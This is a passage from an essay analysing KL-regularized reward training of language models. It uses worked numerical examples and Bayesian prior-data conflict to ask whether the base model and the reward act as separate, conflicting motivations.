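and the training objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x) + β log π0(x) ] + β H(π)

The score r + β log π0 now combines the reward and the base model. At β = 1, it is −0.357 for praise, −0.386 for the hint and 0.004 for the critique. The rest of the penalty is an entropy term, which doesn't depend on which reply has which probability.

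This argument avoids the difficulty with the earlier single score, r', which included the probabilities of the model being trained and was the same for every reply at the optimum. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that such a reward keeps changing during training, so the objective isn't an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The score r + β log π0 doesn't change during training, and it ranks the critique first, praise second and the hint third, the same order as their probabilities in the trained model.

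*Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) notes that the KL penalty becomes the entropy term when the base model is uniform. The result is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established method in which an agent pursues one reward while keeping its actions varied. So the trained model behaves just like an agent with one reward and some randomness. We don't need two conflicting desires to explain why a person usually orders the same dish but sometimes tries another.

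The taste for randomness could be called a second motivation, since it pulls against the score; without it, the optimum would be to give the critique every time. But this isn't the supposed conflict between the base model and the reward. Designers can also set the two parts of the penalty separately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and an additional entropy bonus, each with its own coefficient. Adding such a bonus with a coefficient of 1 to the poem example would flatten the optimum to 0.314, 0.310 and 0.376 and leave the order of the replies unchanged.

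The argument proves too much. Suppose that for Williams's man in the comfortable chair, a drink is worth 5 and staying seated is worth 4. We can give him a single utility that assigns 5 to getting up and 4 to staying, and he maximizes it by getting up. He still has two desires that he can't both satisfy, and the utility has those values because he has those desires. Any two desires whose strengths add can be combined in this way, so if a combined score were enough to show that there is only one motivation, people would never have conflicting desires either.

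We can get a single score without adding anything. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward that is 1 for whatever an agent does and 0 for everything else. Leontius maximizes one such reward both when he covers his head and when he runs up to the corpses. Since a single score exists for any behavior, we can't infer from its existence how many motivations produced the behavior.

A defender of the single score can reply that the man is different because we have other evidence about him. If he has a drink, his thirst goes away but he still wants to stay in the chair. The three probabilities give us no such evidence about the model, so perhaps the combined score is all it has. That may be true, but it would be a fact about the inside of the model, which rewriting the objective can't establish.

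The single score's ranking of the replies also changes with β. At β = 3 the scores are −1.07, −3.16 and −5.99, which puts praise first and the critique last. At β = 0.5 they are −0.18, 0.31 and 1.50, which reverses the order. With a single score, we would have to attribute different motivations to the three trained models, whereas with two factors we can attribute the same two motivations to all of them, weighted differently. The two-factor description is simpler for the three models taken together, but not for any one of them, since each was trained with only one β.

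### Multiplying or mixing

A mixture of the base model and the reward would keep the two separate. Rescaling exp(r) to sum to 1 turns the reward into a distribution, with probabilities of 0.042 for praise, 0.114 for the hint and 0.844 for the critique. The mixture then draws each reply from either the base model or this reward distribution, chosen by a fair coin toss.

| | Praise | Hint | Critique |
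|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Reward component | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.371 | 0.182 | 0.447 |
| Product, β = 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 |

The mixture and the product don't look very different, but in the mixture each reply comes from either the reward component or the base model. A critique came from the reward component with probability 0.844/(0.844 + 0.050), or 0.94, and praise came from the base model with about the same probability. A person who behaved like this would sometimes act on one motive and sometimes on the other.

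We can't do this calculation for the product, because no coin toss chooses between the factors. We can still measure how much each one matters. Without the reward, the critique's probability would be 0.05 instead of 0.421, and without the base model's leanings it would be 0.844. Both factors influence every reply the model gives, so these figures don't show that 94%, or any other share, of the critiques came from the reward.

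Machine learning researchers call a distribution of this kind a product of experts. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the phrase for a way of building a complicated model from simple ones. In *Products of Experts* (1999), he suggests that one expert for sentences could ensure that the tenses agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number. A sentence that satisfies only the first expert gets a low probability. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) compares a mixture to a logical "or", since any one component can admit an outcome, and a product to a logical "and", since every expert must admit it.

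The reward factor fits this definition even though it isn't a probability. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) requires only that each factor be positive, which an exponential always is. But an expert in this sense is a mathematical function, and the word doesn't imply that it has opinions or desires.

Hinton valued products of experts because they can be much sharper than the individual experts. Two vague experts that restrict different things can together leave only a few possibilities. In the poem example, the product is less sharp than either expert. The base model has an entropy of 0.75 nats and the reward component 0.52, but their product has 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three replies. The experts favor opposite replies, so their product is nearly uniform.

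Hinton explains the product with a sampling procedure. Each expert independently draws a sample, and they repeat this until their samples match. In the poem example, the base model's and the reward component's samples would match about once in ten rounds, and the matching replies would have exactly the probabilities 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. A critique produced this way has been drawn by both experts, whereas a mixture would take it from only one of them.

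Other machines would produce the same distribution. In one, the base model could draft every reply, and a filter could accept every critique but only 14% of hints and 5% of praise. The reward would then serve only to reject drafts. In another, the reward component could draft the replies, and the filter could favor those that were likely under the base model. A third machine could simply store the three final probabilities and sample from them.

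In the machine with two samplers and in either machine with a filter, an engineer could change one factor without changing the other while the machine was running. In the machine with the list, the engineer could change only the list.

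## A reply of two steps: how the base model enters the reward's factor

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score comes at the end of the reply, while the KL penalty is spread across the tokens. To follow the tilted optimum, the model needs a rule for choosing each token, and the reward alone can't supply one because it doesn't score unfinished replies.

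### From whole replies to single tokens

Write s for the text so far and a for the next token. The probability that a reply from the optimum begins with s is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that begin that way. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from this sum. Each reply's base probability is the probability of s times the probability of the rest given s, so π0(s) comes out in front:

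π*(s) = π0(s) E[ exp(r/β) | s ] / Z

The expectation is an average over the ways the base model itself would finish the reply. Its logarithm, times β, is the look-ahead value:

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

The probability of token a after s is π*(s,a)/π*(s). Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( (V(s,a) − V(s))/β )

where V(s,a) is the look-ahead value of the text with a added. The rule has the same form as the tilted optimum for whole replies, with V(s,a) in place of the reward and V(s) doing the job of the normalizing constant. For a finished reply, V is simply the reward. Before the first token, V is β log Z.

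One can also reach the rule by working backwards, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, do. They begin with the last token and calculate the value of each shorter text from the values of the texts one token longer:

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp( V(s,a)/β )

The backward steps reduce to the single expectation above because adding a given token to a given text has only one possible result.

The reply-level formula splits exactly into one term per token. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the optimum to its probability under the base model. Over a whole reply, these terms sum to r/β − log Z, an identity that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) treats as standard.

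### Answering "Yes" before making the claim

Suppose a user asks a model whether it knows who designed a certain bridge. The base model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. After "Yes" it names a designer, and the name is wrong 80% of the time. A wrong name earns a reward of −2, a right one earns 1, and "No" ends the reply and earns 0. Let β be 1, and let the name count as a single step.

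The average of exp(r) after "Yes" is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.652, so V(Yes) is log 0.652, or −0.43. V(No) is 0. The optimum multiplies the base model's nine-to-one odds of "Yes" by 0.652, so it answers "Yes" with probability 0.854. After "Yes", it gives a wrong name only 17% of the time.

If the base model were worse at naming designers, so that it was wrong 99% of the time after "Yes", and nothing else changed, V(Yes) would drop to −1.83 and the optimum would answer "Yes" with probability 0.592.

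| | Base, 80% wrong | Its optimum | Base, 99% wrong | Its optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", wrong name | 0.720 | 0.142 | 0.891 | 0.492 |
| "Yes", right name | 0.180 | 0.712 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| "No" | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.408 |
| "Yes" in total | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.900 | 0.592 |

The rewards and the base model's odds for the first word are the same in both cases. The optimal policy outputs "Yes" less often because of how the base model would have continued the reply.

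The KL penalty explains why. In the first case, the optimum departs from the base model by 0.80 nats, of which 0.79 come from the second step, where it corrects the names. The worse base model rarely produces the right name, so making right names likely incurs a larger penalty. Its optimum departs by 0.52 nats, of which 0.33 come from the first step, because saying "No" avoids a wrong name with a smaller penalty than correcting it would.

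### The coefficient and the look-ahead

The exponential in the look-ahead value gives good continuations more weight than they have in the base model's average reward, because the optimum will go on to favor them. After "Yes", the base model that errs 80% of the time would earn −1.4 on average, while V(Yes) is −0.43.

The size of this extra amount depends on β. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the value approaches the base model's average reward when β is very large and the best possible reward when β is very small. In the bridge example, the first limit is −1.4 for the better base model and −1.97 for the worse one, and the second is 1 for both.

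| β | V(Yes), 80% wrong | V(Yes), 99% wrong | "Yes" at the optimum, 80% wrong | "Yes" at the optimum, 99% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.32 | −1.97 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −1.83 | 0.854 | 0.592 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −1.19 | 0.931 | 0.453 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

V(No) is 0 throughout, so the sign of V(Yes) shows which first word the reward favors. For the better base model, the reward favors "No" at β = 1 and "Yes" at β = 0.5, switching at about β = 0.64. What the base model does after the first word can also reverse the result. At β = 1, the reward would favor "Yes" if the base model gave wrong names less than about two-thirds of the time.

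This complicates the opposition test, in which we check whether two states favor different acts. Over whole replies, the reward always ranks a right name above "No" and "No" above a wrong name. But at the first word, whether the reward opposes the base model's preference for "Yes" depends on the coefficient and on what the base model would do next.

Some methods use the plain average. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines the value of a partial reply as the expected reward if the base model completes it. This is the right quantity for a model that steers one token and leaves the rest to the base model. Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show how it can lead to the wrong choice when the model keeps steering. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the other, the base model gets a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.05. As β shrinks,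 a model that steers by averages comes to choose the first branch, while the tilted optimum comes to choose the second and then the continuation with a reward of 1.

### Tokens that make no difference

If every likely next token leads to the same look-ahead value, the exponent in the token rule is zero and the optimum matches the base model. Many tokens in a long answer are presumably like this, since starting a sentence with "So" rather than "Thus" rarely affects the reward. We expect a model near the optimum to differ from its base mostly where the choice of token does affect the reward.

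Real models look something like that. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained on mathematics with their bases. Given the same text so far, the trained model and its base ranked different next tokens highest at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the base model was much less certain at those positions than elsewhere. When the team generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's token at each disagreement, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. Neither model chose tokens at random, so the substitutions had to reproduce the trained model's own answer, and the informative result is how few were needed.

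*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, reports a more telling experiment in the other direction. Putting a small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers brought accuracy down to the base model's level. The team also found that next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another.

The first of those methods has no KL penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the pattern. The pattern also doesn't show that either model is near a tilted optimum. The first method also changed some choices the base model had been confident about. But the experiments suggest that a few early words can determine how a whole answer turns out, as "Yes" does in the bridge example.

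### Separate change, one step at a time

For whole replies, the two factors vary independently. Replacing the base model that is wrong 80% of the time with the one that is wrong 99% of the time changes π0(x) but not exp(r(x)/β). At the first word, however, the same replacement changes the reward's pull from −0.43 to −1.83.

The reward's factor depends on the base model only through later steps, and the base model's odds for each token don't depend on the reward. If the base model started with "Yes" half the time instead of nine times in ten, but continued in the same way, V(Yes) and V(No) would not change. No steps follow the last one, so the pull there toward a right name over a wrong one is 3 whichever base model we use.

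So each step still has two terms that can vary separately. The first comes from the base model's probabilities at this step. The second combines the reward with the base model's probabilities at all later steps, so the two terms don't separate the base model from the reward.

The second term can also vary with position when the reward and the base model's habits don't. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) studies a simplified base model whose next-token probabilities depend only on the last few tokens, with a reward that adds up scores for neighboring pieces of text. Although the base model follows the same rule at every position, the optimum generally doesn't, because the look-ahead term depends on how much text remains. Far from the end, the optimum's rule becomes nearly constant.

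The test of separate change applies to a finished, running system, and Zhou and colleagues built one where it can be tried. They left the base model's weights unchanged and trained a second, smaller network to predict the rewards that the base model's continuations would earn. At each token, the system combines the base model's probabilities with a look-ahead value computed from these predictions. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, this raised accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 69.1% to 78.4%. Steering by the average reward did nearly as well, at 77.8%, but moved the model more than twice as far from the base.

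Someone running this system can change β without retraining anything, because the second network predicts rewards and β enters only afterwards. But swapping in another base model would make that network's predictions out of date, because it learned what the old base model would go on to write.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labor for models available only through a company's interface. The base model makes several attempts at a task in parallel, and a separate value network, trained on the base model's earlier attempts, helps determine which to drop and which to copy. In both systems, the reward component is separate and could be switched off, and it works by predicting what the base model will do.

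### A belief or a rival motive?

People's desires also act through their expectations. Suppose a man wants to stay on good terms with his brother. He enjoys talking about politics, but he expects to lose his temper if the subject comes up at dinner. His wife tells him that he loses it more often than he realizes, and he becomes less inclined to raise the subject. His expectation has changed, but he cares about his brother and enjoys talking about politics as much as before.

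We would still call the man's concern for his brother a separate motivation, even though its effect on his conversation depends on what he expects. When someone's beliefs about what leads to what change, what they want as a means has to change too, but what they want for its own sake need not. If the reward factor is a motivation, r corresponds to what the man wants for its own sake, and the low value of V(Yes) corresponds to his reluctance to bring up politics. The dependence of V on the base model is then no evidence against a motivation that aims at reward. It also gives the base model a role inside that motivation, as the source of its expectations, and to that extent the base model looks less like a rival.

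But the comparison covers only half of what the base model does. If every reply earned the same reward, no forecast would matter, and the optimal policy would still answer "Yes" nine times in ten. A belief about an act's consequences doesn't incline anyone toward the act if they don't care about the consequences. So the base model's leaning at the current step is a habit or a motive, not a belief.

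Even the forecast is odd as a belief, because it is about the base model, which will not write the rest of the reply. It assumes wrong names 80% of the time after "Yes", whereas the optimum gives them 17% of the time. A man who had learned to control his temper but still avoided politics because of how he used to behave would be making a similar mistake.

Zhou and colleagues give a second interpretation of V that avoids this. V is also the highest achievable value, from this point on, of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. After "Yes", the optimum's continuations earn 0.50 on average and depart from the base model by 0.93 nats, and the difference is −0.43 again. Here V is based on a correct prediction of the trained model's behavior, and the base model's probabilities determine the penalty for that behavior, which is closer to a motive than a forecast is.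 The man might avoid politics even though he knows he can keep his temper, because keeping it takes so much effort.

The two interpretations give the same number for every text, so we can't determine from the formula whether the base model supplies beliefs or penalties. The formula also doesn't imply that a trained network represents V. We could test this by altering the trained model so that it names the wrong designer more often, without changing anything else that affects its first word. A model that looks ahead while it writes should then answer "Yes" less often, whereas one that only learned the odds would answer "Yes" as often as before.

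## A prior and a likelihood ten units apart: conflict inside a posterior

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence, also multiplies two factors and rescales the result. If the tilted optimum is an application of Bayes' rule, its two factors are sources of information. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s what to do when two such sources disagree badly.

Suppose a cook wants to know how many degrees too hot her oven runs. Her prior is the probability she gives to each possible error before measuring anything. She then puts a thermometer in the oven. The likelihood is the probability of the reading she gets, worked out for each possible error in turn. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, her revised probabilities:

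posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / Z

Here θ is the oven's error, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is also the probability the cook would have given this reading before she took it.

### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as a prior over replies and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In their appendix, where β is 1, they define a binary variable for whether a reply is "optimal" and set the probability that reply x is optimal to exp(r(x)). Since no probability exceeds 1, the reward can't be above zero. For example, r(x) could be the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive. The posterior is then the base model's distribution over replies, conditioned on the reply being inoffensive, and Z is the share of the base model's replies that are inoffensive.

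They conclude from two comparisons that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty makes a model collapse onto a few replies. Generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, fits a model to a similar target distribution and gets comparable results. They argue that fine-tuning works because it fits the model to the target, and that maximizing reward is just one way to do that.

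One objection is that designers who want varied replies could reward variety directly, and then the collapse would be a fault in the reward rather than in the framework. Another is that a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person over many turns is making decisions, which is what reinforcement learning was designed for. Even if the argument holds, it is about why a training method succeeds and leaves open what the trained network contains.

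*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the result and calls the optimum a Gibbs posterior, which is what Bayes' rule gives when the exponential of a score replaces the probability of the data. Here that exponential is exp(r/β), which the paper calls a "pseudo-likelihood". The same scheme covers a model that learns from worked examples in its prompt, where the prior is over possible tasks and the likelihood is the probability of the examples under each task. A reward, unlike that likelihood, needn't be the probability of anything.

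A genuine likelihood comes with its own weight, because the thermometer's accuracy determines how much one reading should change the cook's estimate. With a pseudo-likelihood, somebody has to set the weight by choosing β. Statisticians who distrust their model of the data do something similar when they raise the likelihood to a power, which corresponds to 1/β. Some of them estimate that power from the data, so the choice needn't be arbitrary. But Korbak and colleagues admit that their interpretation gives designers little help in choosing hyperparameters, the training settings that include β.

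### Conditioning the base model

*Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes a related view called the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". It holds that a model trained with RLHF still predicts text, rather than having become some sort of agent. On this view, reward training in effect gives the base model a further fact about the text it has to predict, so the trained model predicts from the base model's distribution restricted by some condition.

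Their simplest example is a model that predicts camera images and earns a reward of 1 if there is a cat in the frame and 0 otherwise. Maximizing that reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. A KL penalty weakens the update, so images without cats keep some probability.

If the hypothesis is true of a model, the model can favor high-reward replies without wanting anything. A theatergoer who hears that tonight's reviewer is severe will expect a severe review without hoping for one. In the poem example, the model would give critiques because the condition made them likely.

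It is difficult to find out what the condition is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a rater rewards images they find beautiful, the model might condition on the world being more beautiful than its training data suggested, on that rater's taste, or on the images coming from a sycophant who wants the rater's approval. Similarly, a model rewarded for helpfulness might condition on the text coming from a helpful AI, or from an AI pretending to be helpful. The predicted character would then have a motive even if the predictor had none, and it is hard to say whether that motive belongs to the model.

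They suggest reducing the ambiguity by asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They also acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis. After RLHF, models often produce one kind of high-reward output and stop producing others that may be equally good, which exact conditioning wouldn't cause.

### Averaging two sources that disagree

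The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example of a prior and likelihood that strongly disagree in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data*. The prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the likelihood is normal with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. In the cook's case, she is fairly sure that her oven is accurate to within a degree or two, but an equally precise thermometer shows that it is 10 degrees too hot.

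Leaving out constants, the logarithms of the two factors are −θ²/2 and −(θ − 10)²/2. Their sum is

−(θ − 5)² − 25

The first term describes a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.7. The cook is now more certain than either source was, but of a value that both had almost ruled out. As Gelman says, the calculation gives no warning of a problem.

For sources a distance d apart, the sum is −(θ − d/2)² − d²/4. The distance moves the center of the posterior but doesn't affect its width. The term d²/4 is the same for every θ, so it disappears when we rescale.

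The remainder test checks whether the losing side leaves a trace, and here each source does, since it pulled the estimate halfway towards itself. But the posterior doesn't reveal whether the two sources conflicted. The cook would have ended up with exactly the same posterior if the prior and the thermometer had both been centered on 5.

Other ways of combining the sources do show when they conflict. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, use a set of priors chosen so that the range of conclusions widens when prior and data clash. Suppose the cook can't say whether her prior's standard deviation should be 1 or 2. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too hot, her estimate is between 0.5 and 0.8. If it reads 10, her estimate is between 5 and 8, and she can tell from the wider range that something is wrong.

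### Checking the data against the prior

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (2006), Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov look for the conflict before combining the prior and the likelihood. They distinguish two ways a Bayesian analysis can go wrong. The data may be surprising whatever the true parameter value is, in which case the model of how the data arise is at fault. Or some parameter values would make the data unsurprising, but the prior gives those values little or no probability. They call only the second case prior-data conflict, and check for it after finding nothing wrong with the model of the data.

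Their check uses the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible observation before anyone makes it. The cook's reading is the oven's error plus the thermometer's error. Each has a variance of 1, so the reading has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. A reading of 10 is therefore 10/1.41, or about 7, standard deviations from what she expected. Dividing by the prior's standard deviation of 1 would give 10, which overstates the surprise because part of the difference could come from the thermometer's error.

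They then calculate a P-value, the probability of an observation no more likely than the actual one:

| Reading | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviations from expectation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.0000000000015 |

The same check works for proportions. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior puts most of its probability on success rates below one half. The P-value is about 0.0001 when a sample of ten contains nine successes, and 0.74 when it contains one.

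Detecting a conflict is separate from deciding whether it matters. As data accumulate, the prior's influence on the posterior vanishes, but a check for conflict can still show that the prior was badly placed. Some statisticians see no need for a check when the prior is someone's sincere opinion, since a conflict wouldn't oblige that person to give it up. Evans and Moshonov reply that knowing about the conflict is still useful, especially to other people who will use the results.

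### Discarding one source

The averaging in Gelman's example comes from the shape of the bell curve. The slope of its logarithm grows in proportion to the distance from the center, so the prior and the likelihood each pull the estimate toward their own center like a spring, harder the further away the estimate is. Because the two curves are equally wide, the pulls balance halfway between the centers.

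Student's t distribution looks much like the bell curve near its center, but its probabilities fall off more slowly in the tails. With 2 degrees of freedom, the tails are very heavy, and the pull toward the center is strongest about 1.4 units out and weakens beyond that. At a distance of 10, a normal prior pulls with a strength of 10 and this one with 0.3.

McElreath (2023), in *Demonstration of how normal and student-t distributions interact in Bayesian updating*, published code that combines the two kinds of distribution with the sources ten units apart. With the same settings, the cook would get these results:

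| Prior, centered on 0 | Likelihood, centered on 10 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | One peak, at 5 |
| Student's t | Normal | One peak, at 9.7 |
| Normal | Student's t | One peak, at 0.3 |
| Student's t | Student's t | Peaks at 0.2 and 9.8, with a dip between them |

In the second row the cook mostly abandons her prior, and in the third she mostly ignores the thermometer. In the last row she concludes that either her prior or the thermometer is wrong but can't tell which, and her posterior has two peaks, each about seven times as high as the dip at 5. That posterior is still the product of the prior and the likelihood, although it looks like a mixture of them.

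O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that a source of information with heavy enough tails loses its influence as the conflict grows. They caution that the proofs don't yet cover models as complicated as those in everyday use. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, studies the problem for regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several measured quantities. He finds that a Student prior is only partly rejected when its center is far from the data. The prior stops pulling the estimate towards its center, but "a trace remains" that affects how uncertain all the estimates are. With still heavier tails, this trace disappears.

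Discarding one source fits Williams's account of conflicting beliefs, in which a person who decides that one belief is false stops holding it. Two normal distributions produce something more like a compromise between desires, even though both of the cook's sources are still about the oven's temperature. So a compromise between two factors is weak evidence that they are motives.

When the prior and the likelihood conflict, the one with heavier tails has less influence on the posterior. The statistician chooses the tails in advance, and Gagnon gives the prior heavy tails because he assumes that the data can be trusted.

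Something similar happens in the tilted optimum when the reward has a limited range. In the poem example the rewards run from 0 to 3, so at β = 1 the reward can multiply the odds between two replies by at most exp(3), or about 20. There is no such limit on how improbable the base model can make a reply. If it gave critiques a probability of one in a billion, the optimum would give them at most about 20 in a billion, and in practice the reward for critiques would have almost no effect. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because they limit how far the model can move from its original distribution.

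### The models that connect the sources

Gelman objects to the phrase "prior-data conflict" because data can conflict with a prior only under a model of how the data relate to the question. His real-world example is the "Mississippi miracle", a rise in Mississippi fourth-graders' reading scores after a change in education policy, while national scores were flat and then falling. The reason to doubt the rise is that many earlier claims of dramatic improvement turned out to come from selecting pupils or manipulating data.

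The doubters assume that the Mississippi policy is like a random draw from all such policies, so earlier disappointments are relevant to it. The believers assume that the scores measure reading ability without bias, and that ability would have stayed about the same without the policy. If either side is wrong, the conflict may disappear. For example, people argued about how many weak readers had repeated third grade or an earlier one, which would change who took the fourth-grade test.

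The designers' modelling choices help determine how much conflict there is in the tilted optimum, too. Labelers who prefer a critique to praise haven't said by what factor the critique's probability should rise. Korbak and colleagues note that exponentiating the reward is the standard way to turn preferences into a distribution, but not the only one. To rule out curse words completely, for example, designers can set the probability of every reply that contains one to zero and leave the other replies in their original proportions.

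Suppose the designers of the poem model apply such a rule to praise without criticism. The hint and the critique keep their five-to-one ratio from the base model, so the model hints 83% of the time and gives a full critique 17% of the time. With the exponentiated reward, critiques were more common than hints. Both the rule and the reward treat praise as the worst of the three replies, but only the reward counteracts the base model's tendency to avoid a full critique, and it does so strongly.

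### Z as a record of the conflict

Z is the prior predictive probability of the evidence, so it should be small when the base model and the reward conflict. In the cook's case, Z contains the factor exp(−d²/4), which cancelled out of the posterior. This makes Z about 70 billion times smaller for a reading of 10 than for a reading of 0.

We can't interpret the value of Z in the poem example, 2.384, by itself, because rewards have no fixed zero. Korbak and colleagues require rewards of zero or less, but subtracting any large enough constant would achieve that. The natural choice is to subtract the highest reward, so that the best reply gets 0. The rewards for praise, the hint and the critique then become −3, −2 and 0, and Z becomes 0.119.

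When we produce the tilted optimum by filtering the base model's drafts, Z is the share of drafts that pass, about one in eight.

To express the clash in units of reward, take the logarithm of this share and multiply by −β. Whatever constant the designers add to the rewards, the result is

gap = max r − β log Z

In the poem example at β = 1, the training objective can reach at most 0.87 with this base model, a gap of 2.13 from the highest reward of 3. Of this gap, 1.45 is reward lost because the optimum does not always produce critiques, and 0.68 is the penalty for the optimum's distance from the base model. If the base model gave the three replies equal probability and the rewards stayed the same, the gap would be 0.93.

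That second figure shows a weakness in the measure. A base model that gives every reply equal probability can't be in conflict with the reward, yet the gap isn't zero. This is because the gap measures how much the reward has to change the base model, and an even base model also has to change. We could treat 0.93 as the neutral point and count only the excess, 1.20, as conflict. That is reasonable for three replies but not for all possible strings of text, because a model that gave all strings equal probability would produce gibberish, and almost any real base model would seem to fit the reward by comparison.

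*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem in statistics. It compares how far the posterior has moved from the prior with how far it would typically move if the data came from the prior predictive distribution. One of its measures is the KL divergence. For the cook, the typical value is about 0.35 nats, and a reading of 10 produces 12.6 nats.

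Two of Nott and colleagues' measures have exact counterparts in reward training. The first is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, which the training penalty is based on and which is 0.68 nats in the poem example. The second is the largest log ratio of posterior to prior, which equals the gap divided by β. Nott and colleagues can judge whether such a number is surprisingly large by comparing it with the values they would get from other data drawn from the prior predictive distribution. Designers usually have one reward and no distribution of alternatives. We can invent one by assigning 0, 1 and 3 to the three replies in every possible order. The actual gap of 2.13 is then the largest, since the other five orders give gaps between 0.31 and 1.85, but this comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of alternatives.

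The size of the gap also depends on β:

| β | Gap in reward | Gap divided by β (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.49 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

As β approaches zero, the gap in reward also approaches zero, because the penalty for departing from the base model almost vanishes. The gap in nats rises towards log 20, or 3.00, because the optimum moves all its probability to a reply that the base model gave one time in twenty. Whether a smaller β reduces or increases the conflict therefore depends on whether we measure it in reward or in nats.

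We also can't calculate the gap from the fine-tuned model's probabilities alone, because many pairs of base model and reward would produce the same probabilities, including one with a gap of zero. We need the base model as well, just as the cook needs to remember her prior.

### Whether a reward is evidence

The cook's prior and her thermometer both concern the actual temperature of the oven, and either can be wrong. It is less clear what a base model and a reward could both be right or wrong about. In the inoffensive-text example, it is the share of the base model's inoffensive replies that are, for example, apologies, and the posterior gives that share correctly. But this is a fact about which texts pass a filter. A reward of 3 for critiques doesn't make it more likely that the poem has a weak line.

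Also, nobody observes that a reply is optimal in the way the cook observes her reading. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal with respect to the reward. Designers assume this because they want it to be true, so making the assumption is more like adopting a goal than learning something. Writing a goal as a condition can still be useful. For example, a traveler can assume that she caught her train, work out what she must have done by noon, and then do it.

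Using the same information twice shows the difference between evidence and goals more clearly. If the cook reads the thermometer once and updates on that reading twice, she has made a mistake. Suppose designers run a second round of fine-tuning with the first optimum as the base model and the same reward and coefficient. The new optimum is proportional to π0(x) exp(2r(x)/β), as if they had run one round with half the β. If the reward were evidence, they would have counted it twice. If it expresses what they want, they have only given it more weight, which they may regret but which isn't an error in reasoning. So a reward has a correct β only in special cases, such as when it is the logarithm of a real probability.

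These differences weaken the case for treating the reward as information, but they don't establish that it is a motivation, because the mathematics is compatible with both. Korbak and colleagues derive their result within control as inference, a framework that describes an agent's decisions, including its preferences, as Bayesian inference. The formula that describes the cook, whose only relevant desire is to know the temperature, could therefore also describe an agent torn between two desires.

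Once she has updated, the disagreement is over for her. She may doubt the answer, but no part of her still favors 0 or 10. Suppose instead that two bakers share an oven, and one wants it 10 degrees hotter than the other. If they set it halfway, each is still 5 degrees from what they want, so the distance between their wishes matters even after they compromise. The gap of 2.13 resembles their dissatisfaction, since it measures how far the best compromise falls short of the highest reward. But it is a number in the designers' objective, and a model could produce the three replies in the right proportions without representing that number.

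## Naming the colour of a printed word: the same formula in models of people

Psychologists also use the formula for the tilted optimum to model people acting against a habit. Their best-known example is the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as RED in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They intend to say "blue", but they are so used to reading that "red" comes to mind first. This slows them down, and sometimes they say "red" instead.

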